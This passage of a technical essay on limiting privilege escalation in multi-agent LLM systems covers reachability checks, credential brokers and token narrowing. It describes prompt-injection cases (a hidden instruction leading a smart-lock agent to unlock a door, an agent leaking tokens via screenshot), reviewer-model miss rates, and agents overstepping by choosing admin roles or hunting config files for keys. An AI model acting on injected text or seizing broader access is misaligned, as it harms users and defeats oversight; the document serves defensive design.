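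Kubernetes is stricter about roles, its lists of permissions, than about pods. It normally stops a user from writing a role that includes permissions the user does not have. An auditor who tested only roles would wrongly conclude that users cannot create anything with more permissions than their own, because a pod can run under a more privileged account. The team could put the test pods in a namespace with no highly privileged accounts, or add a rule that rejects any pod naming an account outside an approved list.

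In AWS, Amazon's cloud service, somebody who creates a virtual machine or a small hosted program can attach a role to it, and the program then acts with that role's permissions. As an additional check, the creator needs a separate permission to pass the role to the program. This works well if the permission names one or two weak roles. But a hurried administrator may let the builder pass any role because the tests fail otherwise. The builder can then create a program, pass it an administrator's role and use it to do anything that role allows.

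The program is a deputy that the agent built for itself. The agent writes the code, chooses the program's authority and gives the order to run it, whereas Hardy's compiler had its own purpose and an attacker had to find a way to misuse it.

### Permissions boundaries

In AWS, a permissions boundary sets the maximum permissions a user or role can have, but it does not grant any. A role can do only what both its ordinary policy and its boundary allow. If the policy allows reading the library, changing the library and reading customer records, and the boundary allows reading the library and reading test logs, the role can only read the library.

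A team can let an agent create roles but limit their permissions by requiring the agent to attach a specified boundary to each one. Any role that can itself create roles must have the same restriction, so that the limit also applies to the roles it creates.

The agent must not be able to remove the boundary from a role or edit the policy that defines it. The team also has to limit which roles the agent can pass, because a boundary on new roles doesn't restrict a powerful role that already exists. In some cases, a permission written on an AWS resource itself can apply despite the boundary. An auditor should therefore create a role through the agent's account and test what that role can do.

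A ceiling usually allows more than the current task needs. The builder's boundary might have to cover every library it could ever need, while today's fix needs only one. The broker still has to choose the narrower permission, and keys whose permissions a holder can reduce but not expand help it do that.

### How agents gain authority through other agents and files

A harness that lets agents start sub-agents can repeat the problem with pods. Suppose the reader can ask for a sub-agent and list its tools. If the harness grants every tool on the list, the reader can ask for a sub-agent with access to the private code and tell it what to look for. The harness should instead grant only the listed tools that the reader also has.

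Restrictions based on an agent's history need the same treatment. A harness might stop the builder from posting in public once the builder has read private code. If the builder can start a sub-agent with an empty history and give it a summary of the code, the restriction won't apply to the sub-agent unless the harness passes it on.

An agent that can write to a configuration file can change policy, as it could with Amp's settings file. Write access to other files, such as a list of tool servers to start or a script that runs at the beginning of each session, has a similar effect. The inventory should list write access to each of these files as a creation right, and the harness should keep the files where no agent can write.

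An agent can also get a more privileged agent to act for it, without creating anything. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, using AIOS-AutoGen, a system in which agents broadcast messages to one another. They installed a search agent with a hidden instruction to ask, before every search, for the front door to be unlocked. The search agent had no access to the lock, but a smart-lock agent received the message and opened the door. The attack also worked with a benign search agent when the instruction came from text it had retrieved.

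A fixed plan does not fully prevent this. Ji and colleagues also attacked CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the steps using only the user's request and a separate model handles untrusted text. The owner of a house asked the agent to give his daughter access, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a line with a different ID to that message, so the agent gave the attacker access even though the plan was correct and did not change. For the same reason, anyone asked to approve the creation of "a key for the account in the report" must see the actual account.

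### A policy check on flows between agents

Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, a defence that tracks how information moves between agents and tools. It uses mandatory access control, which means that the agents cannot change the rules. The paper defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. This definition is broader than the safety question because it includes actions an agent already had permission to take, such as the smart-lock agent opening the door. It is also harder to apply, since nobody usually knows the minimum set of actions in advance, so SEAgent looks for suspicious paths instead.

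During each request, SEAgent builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved, with an arrow for each message or result. Every tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. Its labels also show whether its results are trustworthy and whether they contain personal data. Agents and databases have simpler labels. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against a list of policies and can allow the call, block it or ask the user.

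One SEAgent policy blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, even if the path goes through other agents. In the smart-lock example, SEAgent finds a path from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool and blocks the last step. Ordinary code, not a model, makes this decision.

SEAgent blocked every attack that Ji and colleagues tried in two sets of tests. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, workplace and messaging tasks, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.8% of the time against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence. On an extended version of InjecAgent, attacks using poisoned background documents succeeded 50% to 80% of the time against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of harm. SEAgent's policy checks took only a few thousandths of a second.

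These results depend on correct labels, which a language model drafted and people then corrected. There is also much less evidence on confused deputies. Ji and colleagues found no large test of such attacks, so they offer only the smart-lock example. They turned off the labels and policies when they measured how well groups of agents completed ordinary tasks, so the experiment does not show how often the policies would block legitimate work between agents.

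SEAgent's effect on the performance of single agents varied. In one version of the tests, it wrongly blocked only two tasks, and the agent made about as many correct tool calls as the unprotected agent. In another version, which used its memory system, the average fell from 73% to 68%. Ji and colleagues call this drop modest, but for tasks that needed two tools the figure fell from 74% to 50%.

Another of SEAgent's policies would probably stop the software team's assistant from doing its job. The policy blocks any path from untrusted outside information to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity, and every fix to the library starts with a stranger's report. The team could make an exception for that path or have SEAgent ask the engineer each time. But an exception would also let a hostile report through, and an engineer asked dozens of questions a day would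 soon answer carelessly.

SEAgent works especially poorly for things that agents create. It assigns labels in advance and cannot update them while the system runs, so someone would have to label the builder's converter before another agent could safely call it. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the action, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. Users can also allow a pattern permanently, in which case SEAgent adds a policy that takes priority over the old ones.

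Its threat model assumes that tools come from a trusted source and that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them. The first assumption does not hold for the converter, and the second did not hold for OpenAI's agents, which built their message board without outside prompting.

### A reachability check for the assistant

A designer can combine these ideas in a check that is small enough to do on paper for a system of this size:

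1. Write the inventory as a list of facts, such as "the builder can read the private code."
2. Add one example of everything each agent may create, with the most authority it could have.
3. Write down how authority spreads. Anyone who can choose the code a machine runs can use that machine's keys. Anyone who can call a tool can use its authority on any input the tool accepts. Anyone who can read a key can use it.
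4. Remove the broker, on the assumption that it follows its policy, and ignore all deletions.
5. Apply the rules until no new facts appear, then look for anything that should never happen.

The rule about reading keys matters because the take-grant model treats permissions and information separately. Bishop uses extra rules for information, including one for a mailbox that one component writes to and another reads. An access key can travel along any such path. If the builder puts its temporary key in a job on the shared queue, every team that runs nightly builds can use it.

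Suppose that the tool server runs each script with the key of the agent that submitted it, and that the converter accepts a file name. The designer asks whether a stranger who steers only the reader could obtain the private code:

| Step | New fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The builder can read the private code, and the reader can call tools and post public comments | Inventory |
| 1 | The converter is available as a tool | The builder may submit scripts |
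| 2 | The converter can read the private code | It runs with the builder's key |
| 3 | The reader can obtain private files | It gives the converter the name of a private file instead of a sample |
| 4 | Anyone can read those files | The reader posts them in a comment |

The builder did nothing wrong by writing a useful tool, and the reader never received permission to open the private code store. If the designer removes the builder's right to submit scripts and repeats the check, this path disappears. A less drastic fix is to run the converter without a key and send it the contents of one sample file at a time, which makes step 2 fail and lets the team keep its tool.

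The package mirror provides another path. A steered builder could put private code into the names of invented packages, which a steered reader could then find and post. This needs two steered agents instead of one, but a single hostile report can reach both. Narrowing the converter's permissions would not affect this path, so the team would have to close it at the mirror.

Next, the designer asks whether the builder could publish a release. It has no permission to publish, but it can create a branch in the code store, and the build machines automatically run the tests on every new branch. If those machines also hold the key for publishing releases, the builder can add a test that uses it. A hostile issue report could then lead the builder to publish altered software to everyone who installs the library. The right to create a branch can lead to further authority here, as the right to create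 a pod does in the Kubernetes example. The team should test new branches on machines that have no release key.

The check needs repeating whenever the inventory changes or an agent gains a new kind of creation right. A second run that includes the broker and assumes an attacker controls it would show how much depends on the broker.

The check cannot predict an unknown software flaw, but the designer can see what one would expose by adding a fact such as "the reader administers the package mirror" and running the check again. If the result includes the private code or the release key, the mirror has access to something it should not.

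## Decide which component may create what

The reachability check shows which creation rights are dangerous, but the designer still has to assign the rest. For each new queue, tool, key or agent, one component has to judge whether the task needs it, and one has to create it. Researchers and vendors disagree about how much of this a model may do. Some would let only ordinary code create these resources. Others would let a planner create them for its workers, let agents create anything inside a sealed sandbox, or let an agent obtain more authority up to a limit set by its owner.

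### Only ordinary code creates things

In the strictest arrangement, models may request tools, channels and credentials, but only code outside the model may create them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, start from this rule. They trust the program that issues credentials, the services that check those credentials, the stored policy and an append-only log. They treat everything else as possibly hostile, including the planner, its sub-agents, the tool servers and any model that advises on requests.

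The best argument for this is that the limits then hold whatever the model does. A designer need not know how often hostile text will steer the planner, because a steered planner can only send requests, which the code can refuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and reaches a similar conclusion. It does not treat the planner as inherently trustworthy, and it recommends a check outside the model at every tool call.

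The drawback of having code make this decision is that it cannot judge need. The broker can confirm that the builder is working on the date-file task and that the library is on that task's list, but it cannot tell whether the fix requires the library. If the library is not on the list, the broker has to refuse or ask the engineer. A long list lets a steered builder obtain more libraries, while a short one sends the engineer more questions.

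A second model could instead judge whether something is needed. Anthropic does this in auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which a separate model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that the reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

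Fifty-two cases is a small sample, but a miss rate anywhere near 17% is too high for this model to be the only check on creation. It could still be useful as a second check that can block what the code allows, but it should not be able to override the code's refusals.

### A planner creates for its workers

A planner knows more about the task than a broker does, so it can better predict what each worker will need. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends a design called plan-then-execute. A model first writes the whole plan and can specify the tool each step requires. An executor, which may be a smaller model or ordinary code, then carries out the steps one at a time.

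The planner may need no tools, or only a way to list the tools that executors have. The executor gets only the tools for its current step. While it adds up a bill with a calculator, for example, it cannot send email, even if the next step is to email the total. So the planner decides what the executors get but does not have to create anything itself. In the software team's assistant, the plan could state that the second step needs a queue from the reader to the builder, and the broker would create the queue when that step began.

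Because the planner finishes the plan before any agent reads untrusted text, an issue report cannot add a step. The report can still corrupt the data inside a step, just as a line in a message once changed who got access to a house.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) separates agents by how long they last. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term information and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, the system creates a short-lived agent, gives it only the data that the task needs, and shuts it down afterwards. A hostile instruction that reaches the short-lived agent should disappear with it, provided a filter catches anything hostile in the result that agent returns.

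Zhang and colleagues tested their design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Attacks on the defended agent succeeded 4.3% of the time on average. Without attacks, it completed 82% of its tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. The paper's text says that 58.84% of attacks on the undefended agent succeeded, but the paper's results for the four groups of tasks average about 44%, so the improvement is probably smaller than the text suggests. The comparison used only one style of attack, a message telling the agent to do something else first, so it is weak evidence about attackers who study the defence and adapt to it.

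### When the planner has read hostile text

A fixed plan suits tasks whose needs are clear at the start, which is seldom true of fixing software. The assistant's planner could have asked for the queue before anyone opened a report, but the need for the converter and the key emerged only during the work. Creating those two therefore requires a revised plan, and by then the planner has read summaries of strangers' reports. Del Rosario and colleagues favour re-planning when a step fails, but each revision gives hostile text another chance to influence the plan.

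A steered planner is more dangerous than a steered worker because its workers treat its orders as legitimate. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a sub-agent receives the planner's instructions where it would normally find the user's, so every task looks as though the user authorised it. The reviewing model therefore checks each task as the planner hands it over, while it can still distinguish the planner's choices from the user's requests. It also checks the sub-agent's actions before the results go back, but at that point it only adds a warning. Surapani and colleagues note that sub-agents may also have their own credentials, so a steered planner might be able to use authority it never held.

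One precaution is to keep text written by strangers away from the planner. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a two-model design in which a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns only data in a strict format. The assistant's quarantined model could return the number of reports, an identifier for each sample and an error code from a fixed list, and the harness could reject anything else. The planner would miss some useful details, such as a user's correct guess about the cause of the crash.

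The other precaution is to assume that somebody has steered the planner and to limit what it can request. The team lists the kinds of queue and worker that a task may use, and the planner chooses from that list. A steered planner could then request a queue that the task does not need, but not one that is open to the internet. The planner now only makes suggestions to the broker, which seems the best use of it, because its predictions save the engineer time and a wrong one does limited harm.

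### Agents create freely inside a sealed sandbox

An agent can create tools, accounts and queues in a sandbox without asking if nothing can reach into or out of it. For example, the builder could write and discard ten converters in a morning without the broker having to judge whether the task needs each one or the engineer having to answer questions.

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend running agents' code in sandboxes, and Claude Code has one built in. Anthropic rates its sandbox as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

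The drawback is that the sandbox must share nothing. OpenAI's agents also worked in sandboxes, and one shared package server was enough to connect them. The assistant's builder needs packages, private code and sample files, so the team would have to copy these into the sandbox before the task starts and take out a single result at the end. If the fix then needed another library, the team would have to add it and start again.

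The result can also carry tools out of the sandbox. If other agents are to use the builder's converter, it becomes a shared tool rather than a private script. The broker should therefore request approval when something leaves the sandbox, not when an agent first makes it. This avoids many pointless requests, because most of what an agent creates during a task is of no use to anyone else.

Auto mode includes a looser version of this freedom. It lets Claude Code edit files in the project folder without review, since the user can see the changes later in the version history. That is reasonable for most source code, but some files contain instructions that other programs carry out before anybody has looked at the history, such as tests that run on every new branch. The team should keep such files out of the area where agents can write freely.

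### Agents obtain more authority within an owner's limits

Some needs only emerge during the work, and a sealed sandbox cannot meet them. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent should be able to obtain more authority when this happens, but only for a short time and at a price that rises with the risk. Pricing access is an old idea. A report for the US intelligence community suggested in 2004 that employees should spend risk tokens to open documents. The version for agents, which they call elastic least privilege, has five parts:

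- The baseline is the small amount of authority that the agent always holds, at no cost.
- The envelope is the most that the agent can obtain unless its owner changes the policy.
- The ceiling is a set of combinations that the agent may never hold, whatever it can afford. The organisation's security staff set it.
- A lease gives each extra permission an end time. In their example, permission to read lasts up to 60 minutes and permission to write up to 20.
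- The budget is a store of units that extra permissions use up for every minute the agent holds them. It refills slowly, and if it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all the extra permissions at once.

The main example of a ceiling allows an agent to have any two of three properties, but not all three: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to communicate or make changes externally. The price of extra permissions rises as the agent gets closer to having all three, through a multiplier of 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the combination that the agent holds.

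With one of the three properties, p is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1 ÷ 2/3, or 1.5. With two, p is 2/3 and the multiplier is 1 ÷ 1/3, or 3. With all three, p is 1 and the formula would divide by zero, so no budget could be large enough. The issuer checks the ceiling first, however, and refuses such a request before calculating how much of the budget it would use.

Each kind of permission also has a weight, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Suppose a coding agent has been reading public issue reports, so it already has the first property. Permission to read the project's code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public project adds an outside channel and raises the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

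An agent that can see these prices has a reason to read first and write later. In the worked example, the agent holds read access alone for six minutes, adds write access for another six and then gives both back. This uses 93 units, including a small increase for making a second request soon after the first. Asking for both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would use 240.

In a second example, an issue report tells the agent to collect its owner's private code and publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private projects, one a minute, but a ninth would exceed its budget. The owner then receives one question covering 22 private projects, which looks odd for an agent meant to summarise issues. The budget expires ten minutes later, and the issuer withdraws all eight permissions.

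The agent cannot publish the code at any point, because publishing would complete the forbidden combination. Losing the eight permissions does not lift this restriction, since the session keeps its properties until the system discards everything the model has read. So the ceiling prevents the theft, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent sees and for how long. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a leak can take seconds, and they recommend a ceiling or an approval for each use wherever misuse would be irreversible.

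This ceiling would forbid the assistant's current design. Sub-agents share the properties of their session. The reader handles strangers' text and posts public comments, and the builder reads private code, so together they have all three properties. The restriction is justified, because the reachability check found a path from the private code to a public comment. The engineer could post the reader's comments by hand, which would take a few minutes a day, but the package mirror would still count as an outside channel as long as it forwards invented names to public sites.

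A team that wants to use the scheme for creation also has to give each new object its own expiry. The scheme withdraws permissions, but a queue still exists after the agent loses the permission it used to create the queue.

Elastic least privilege is an untested proposal. Its designers call its performance an open question, and their example figures come from a short simulation with illustrative settings. The guarantees also require correct labels and an issuer that controls every route by which the agent can act. OpenAI's package server would have broken the second condition. A steered agent can also deliberately waste the budget to stop legitimate work, although Parkinson and colleagues reasonably regard that as less serious than a leak.

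### Refusals block legitimate work

Refusing all creation can stop an agent from finishing legitimate tasks, although it is the simpler policy. In one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues compared, a model predicted which tools each task would need, and the agent lost access to the rest. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 84% to 71%. The experiment withheld existing tools rather than the right to create new ones, but both restrictions require predicting what a task will need.

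How a system refuses requests also affects whether the agent can finish its task. Another defence in the same comparison stopped the whole task whenever a detector suspected an injection, and completion fell to about 37% even without an attack. Anthropic's auto mode returns each refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user. A broker could do the same, giving the limit that the request exceeded as the reason.

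### People approve almost everything

Designers often send doubtful requests to a person instead of refusing them. Parkinson and colleagues warn that people tend to approve these requests. They cite a vendor (Anthropic) whose users accepted 93% of permission requests in Claude Code. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably for safe commands.

Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It puts the approval rate at 97% and describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers saw one request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

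The testers were working on a project set up for the study, so they had less to lose than they would with their own code. Anthropic also published the result to support its own product, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the drop over a session suggests that an engineer who approves dozens of requests a day would provide little protection.

Frequent requests also lead people to grant far more access than anyone asked for. Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that pre-approve some shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A team that asks its engineer to approve every temporary queue should expect similar shortcuts.

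Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them, so they do pay attention to some questions. Some of those rejections were presumably about the plan's quality rather than its safety. But it still seems sensible to show the engineer one list of the queues and workers a task will need, and to ask individual questions only about unusual requests.

### Agents choose needlessly powerful tools

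An agent that cannot get what it needs may use a more powerful tool that it already has. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. In each task, the agent had six tools that could all do the job, three of which were more powerful than necessary. The less powerful tools gave a temporary error the first time the agent tried them. Six models used a needlessly powerful tool without first trying all the weaker ones in more than 30% of tasks, and three did so in less than 10%.

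Errors made models much more likely to choose a needlessly powerful tool. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in five tasks, in 13 after one failure, and in 35 after two failures. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce needlessly powerful choices. The rate fell from 69% to 63% in one model but rose from 50% to 61% in another.

The study covers the choice between existing tools, and its agents met temporary errors, not refusals. But Anthropic's own incidents suggest that something similar happens in practice. One agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. Another, which had to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Refusing to create a narrow key is therefore safe only if the agent can't get a broad one. When an agent asks for too much, the broker should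 offer the narrower permission instead of just refusing.

Elastic least privilege assumes that agents will choose weaker tools if they can see how much privilege each one has. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this with eight models on the same 544 tasks. They labeled each tool with its type of access and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. Qwen3.5-397B improved the most, using a powerful tool too early in 38% of tasks without the labels and 19% with them. Labels that gave response times in the same format did not help any of the models, so the improvement must have come from the information about privilege.

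Most of this improvement was only a delay in using powerful tools. The agent tried each weaker tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful one, although retrying any of the weaker tools would have worked. The labels worked better with an instruction to prefer low-privilege tools and to retry them before moving to more powerful ones. Qwen3.5-397B then completed 51% of tasks without a powerful tool, compared with 19% at the start. The experiment didn't enforce any restrictions, so it supports adding labels but leaves the budget and the automatic withdrawal untested.

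### What current guidance covers

Official guidance deals with the creation of agents, which is only part of the problem. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which it wrote with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The announcement lists privilege escalation among the risks (CISA, 2026).

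According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the guidance warns that agents can create sub-agents, and that a compromised agent with few permissions can affect a more privileged one that takes its output as input. The assistant's reader and builder are in this position. The trade publication TechInformed lists the guidance's five risk areas as privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. These areas do not separate creating something from using it, so a team that organises its audit around them has to add that distinction.

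The research literature concentrates on how agents use tools. Del Rosario and colleagues explain which existing tools an executor should have at each step. Surapani and colleagues count any request from a model that makes an outside system act as a tool call. A request to create a queue would therefore be checked, but the check would not give the queue an owner or an end date. Surapani and colleagues also list limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main unsolved problems. A quota on new objects is a simple limit of that kind.

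Anthropic's default rules for auto mode are more specific about creation. They block an agent from installing login keys or scheduled jobs that would give it lasting access, and from changing its own permission settings. The reviewing model always checks requests to start a new sub-agent. An auditor could use these rules as a short checklist, although a team that follows the strictest approach would enforce them with ordinary code.

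### An allocation for the assistant

The four approaches work best together. Agents can create what they like in their own sandboxes, as long as nobody else can reach it. Everything shared goes through the broker. The planner proposes queues and extra workers from a fixed list, and the builder asks for tools and keys as needed. No agent may open an account on an outside website. The planner may request extra readers and builders but not another planner, and workers may not request any agents, which keeps cycles out of the can-create graph.

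The table below applies this to the assistant. For shared items, the service in the "create" row acts only on the broker's instruction, and the same service deletes the item when it expires or when the requester no longer needs it. The owner is always a person, because someone has to be accountable for a queue after the agent that requested it is gone.

The quotas in the table are a starting point, set slightly above the one queue, one tool and one key that the date-file task needed. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a way to adjust permissions over time that would also suit quotas. If an agent needs the same extra permission in most of its recent tasks, the system proposes making it permanent. It also proposes removing permissions that the agent never uses. The owner decides, since frequent need does not show that permanent access is safe.

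| | Private scripts and files | Queue | Shared tool | Temporary key | Extra worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Not needed | Planner, from a fixed list | Builder | Builder | Planner, from a fixed list |
| Approve | Allowed in advance by the sandbox settings | Broker | Engineer, after automatic tests | Broker for listed libraries, otherwise the library's maintainer | Broker |
| Create | Any agent, in its own sandbox | Queue service | Tool server | Identity provider | Harness |
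| Use | The agent that made them | Reader writes, builder takes | Builder, on one sample at a time | Builder, to download one library | Planner assigns it one step |
| Delete | Harness | Queue service, with any leftover messages | Tool server | Identity provider | Harness |
| Owner | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer | Library's maintainer | Engineer |
| Quota | 5 GB per sandbox | Two per task | Two per task | One at a time, three per task | Two at a time |
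| Expiry | End of the run | End of the task, or eight hours | End of the task, unless the engineer adopts it | One hour | End of its step |

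## Issue credentials through a broker

The temporary key in the allocation above covers one library and lasts an hour. A permanent key to everything the builder might need would save the broker some work, but the builder could leak it. Tests by the identity company Okta show several ways this can happen.

Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that can run on different models. In one test, they told an agent to fill in the enquiry form of a made-up pie business. In the email address field, the agent entered every credential it had, including passwords, API keys (strings that let a program use a service) and a GitHub access token, though nobody had asked for them. The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a model without the usual safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about better-trained models.

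An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took more effort to trick. Kirk and Daly assumed that its user had given it full access to a computer, and that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account the user controlled it from. The attacker asked the agent to retrieve a login token but not to show it in Telegram, saying that would be unsafe. The agent praised this caution and displayed the token in a window on the user's screen. The attacker then reset the agent, which erased its memory of displaying the token, and asked for a screenshot. The agent posted one to Telegram with the token visible. In another test, an agent revealed the token for a Gmail account before warning its user to cancel it.

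These demonstrations do not show how often agents fail, and Okta sells software for controlling agents' access. Kirk and Daly also found that Claude models often noticed suspicious requests. But the screenshot test is hard to dismiss, because after the reset the model no longer knew why the request was dangerous. Kirk and Daly advise organisations to limit what agents can access and avoid long-lived tokens, and a broker can help with both.

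### One key from request to expiry

Suppose the engineer starts the date-file task at 9:00, and at 11:00 the builder finds that it needs the restricted library. The limits on its access are already set by then. In Silverlock (*The Agent Access Model*), a design published by the network company Cloudflare, the owner writes a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, it gets only the permissions that the template, the person starting it and the agent service all have. The task therefore can't download a library unless the engineer who started it is allowed to.

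The builder's harness first authenticates with a workload identity, which identifies a running program much as a login identifies a person. In SPIFFE, a standard for workload identity, the program receives a certificate tied to where and how it is running, and must renew it regularly. The builder, reader and planner would each have their own certificate, instead of sharing one login as they do on the package mirror. The builder's certificate proves that the request came from its harness, but cannot show whether hostile text has steered its model.

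The broker then checks the request against the task's limits and the quota of one key at a time. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* proposes three levels of approval. A broker grants low-risk requests itself and sends moderate-risk ones to a person who can answer later. For the riskiest, it waits until a person approves the request and confirms their own identity a second way. The restricted library is on the task's list, so the broker approves the request.

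Next, the broker obtains the key, an OAuth access token, from the identity provider. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. With an extension called token exchange, a program can trade one token for another that works at fewer services or permits fewer actions. The new token can also record who is acting and on whose behalf, so the log can show that the builder acted for the planner, which acted for the engineer. The standard leaves it to the issuer's policy how much to narrow the token, so a badly configured issuer could return one as broad as the one it received.

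An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. A sender-constrained token works only if the sender can also prove that it holds a particular secret key. In one method, DPoP, the program signs a proof with that key for each request. In Silverlock's design, the harness holds the key and the model never sees it. If the builder pasted such a token into a web form, a thief could not use it from another machine without also stealing the key.

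On every download, the mirror checks that the token's signature is genuine, that the token has not expired and is still valid, that the right harness sent it, and that it covers the requested library. A DPoP proof covers a request's method and address but not its contents, so a harness could approve one set of instructions and then send another under a valid proof. Silverlock therefore requires the harness to finalize the whole request before checking it, and to send exactly what it checked.

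Each check adds a log entry that includes the task, the action, the result and the person the agent was acting for. The broker, the harness and the network controls write these entries, because hostile text could also influence the model's account of what it did.

The token expires at noon. If the builder finishes at 11:10, its harness notifies the broker, and the identity provider cancels the token early. The mirror has to check whether a token has been cancelled, because if it checked only the signature and expiry time, it would keep accepting this one until noon. If the builder needs more time, the broker repeats the original checks before renewing the token, and it cannot extend the token past the end of the task.

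### Narrowing a token over two delegations

The engineer delegated part of their permission to the planner, which delegated a smaller part to the builder.

| | Engineer's permission | Planner's token | Builder's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries | All those the team may use | Three listed for the date-file task | The restricted library |
| Actions | Download and publish | Download | Download |
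| Ends | When the engineer leaves the team | When the task ends, or at 17:00 | When the builder finishes, or at 12:00 |
| Works only from | The engineer's login | The planner's harness | The builder's harness |
| Chain in the log | Engineer | Engineer, planner | Engineer, planner, builder |

Macaroons, a token format that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let any holder add restrictions to a token but not remove them. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret with text to produce a code. Someone who has the code and the text cannot work out the secret.

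Suppose, in a simplified version, that the identity provider and the mirror share a secret K. The planner's token contains restriction A, "three listed libraries, download only, until 17:00," and the code s1 = HMAC(K, A). To narrow the token, the planner adds restriction B, "the restricted library only, until 12:00," and calculates s2 = HMAC(s1, B). It gives the builder A, B and s2, but not s1.

The mirror holds K, so it can calculate s1 from A, then s2 from B, and compare s2 with the builder's code. If the builder deleted B, it would have to present s1, which it cannot calculate from s2. If it changed noon to midnight in B, the codes would not match. The builder could still add a third restriction, C, by calculating HMAC(s2, C).

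Biscuit tokens work similarly but use public-key signatures, so the mirror can check them without holding a secret that could also be used to make them.

A holder can narrow either kind of token without contacting the issuer, but the broker then has no record of the new token and cannot count it towards a quota. If a sender constraint limits the planner's token to the planner's harness, the builder cannot use it. Nobody can replace that restriction with one for the builder's harness, so the issuer has to make a new token.

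*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) therefore has a broker make every new token. The broker copies the old token's restrictions, adds tighter ones and ties the new token to its holder. If the broker later cancels the planner's token, the builder's stops working too. This suits the assistant better than letting the holder narrow a token, because the broker can refuse, count and cancel each one.

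The planner still has its own wider token after passing on a narrower one. Because the planner never needs to download anything itself, the mirror should reject the wider token, and the planner should be able to use it only to request other tokens from the broker.

### Should the agent hold the token?

In the example so far, the builder's harness holds a short-lived token. Alternatively, the agent can send its request without a secret, and the broker can add the secret before forwarding the request to the service. The agent never has the secret, so it cannot reveal it.

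Hartman uses the first design. In his example, an agent reads performance data from AWS, queries a database, opens a ticket and alerts the staff on call. Without a broker, the agent would hold four long-lived credentials at once. With one, it gets a token that can only read the performance data and expires after 60 seconds, and it must request another before querying the database. Hartman argues that an attacker who takes over the agent before that second request cannot reach the database, because the agent does not have the token yet. That is true of an attacker who only steals the first token. But an attacker who steers the agent can make it request the database token, and the broker may well issue it, because querying the database is part of the agent's job.

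The second design also works with services that accept only a permanent key. Its main drawback is that the broker has to hold all those keys, so an attacker who takes over the broker gets them. The broker has to handle every request and attach each key only to requests for the right service. Otherwise, a steered agent could make the broker send a key to an attacker's website.

| What happens | Agent holds a short-lived token | Broker attaches the secret |
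|---|---|---|
| The agent pastes its credentials into a form | The token soon expires, and is no use elsewhere if it is sender-constrained | The agent has no secret to paste |
| A steered agent asks for a forbidden library | The mirror refuses | The broker refuses |
| A steered agent downloads a permitted library and publishes it | Neither the token nor the mirror prevents this | The broker does not prevent this |
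| The service accepts only a permanent key | The design does not work | The design works |

A team can use both methods. The package mirror can accept short-lived tokens, so the builder's harness can hold one. If the public issue tracker accepts only a permanent key, the broker should attach that key to the reader's requests.

If a token is stored in the builder's sandbox rather than in the harness, any command the builder runs there can access it. If the proof key is also in the sandbox, a steered builder can send both to a thief.

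### A test of a broker

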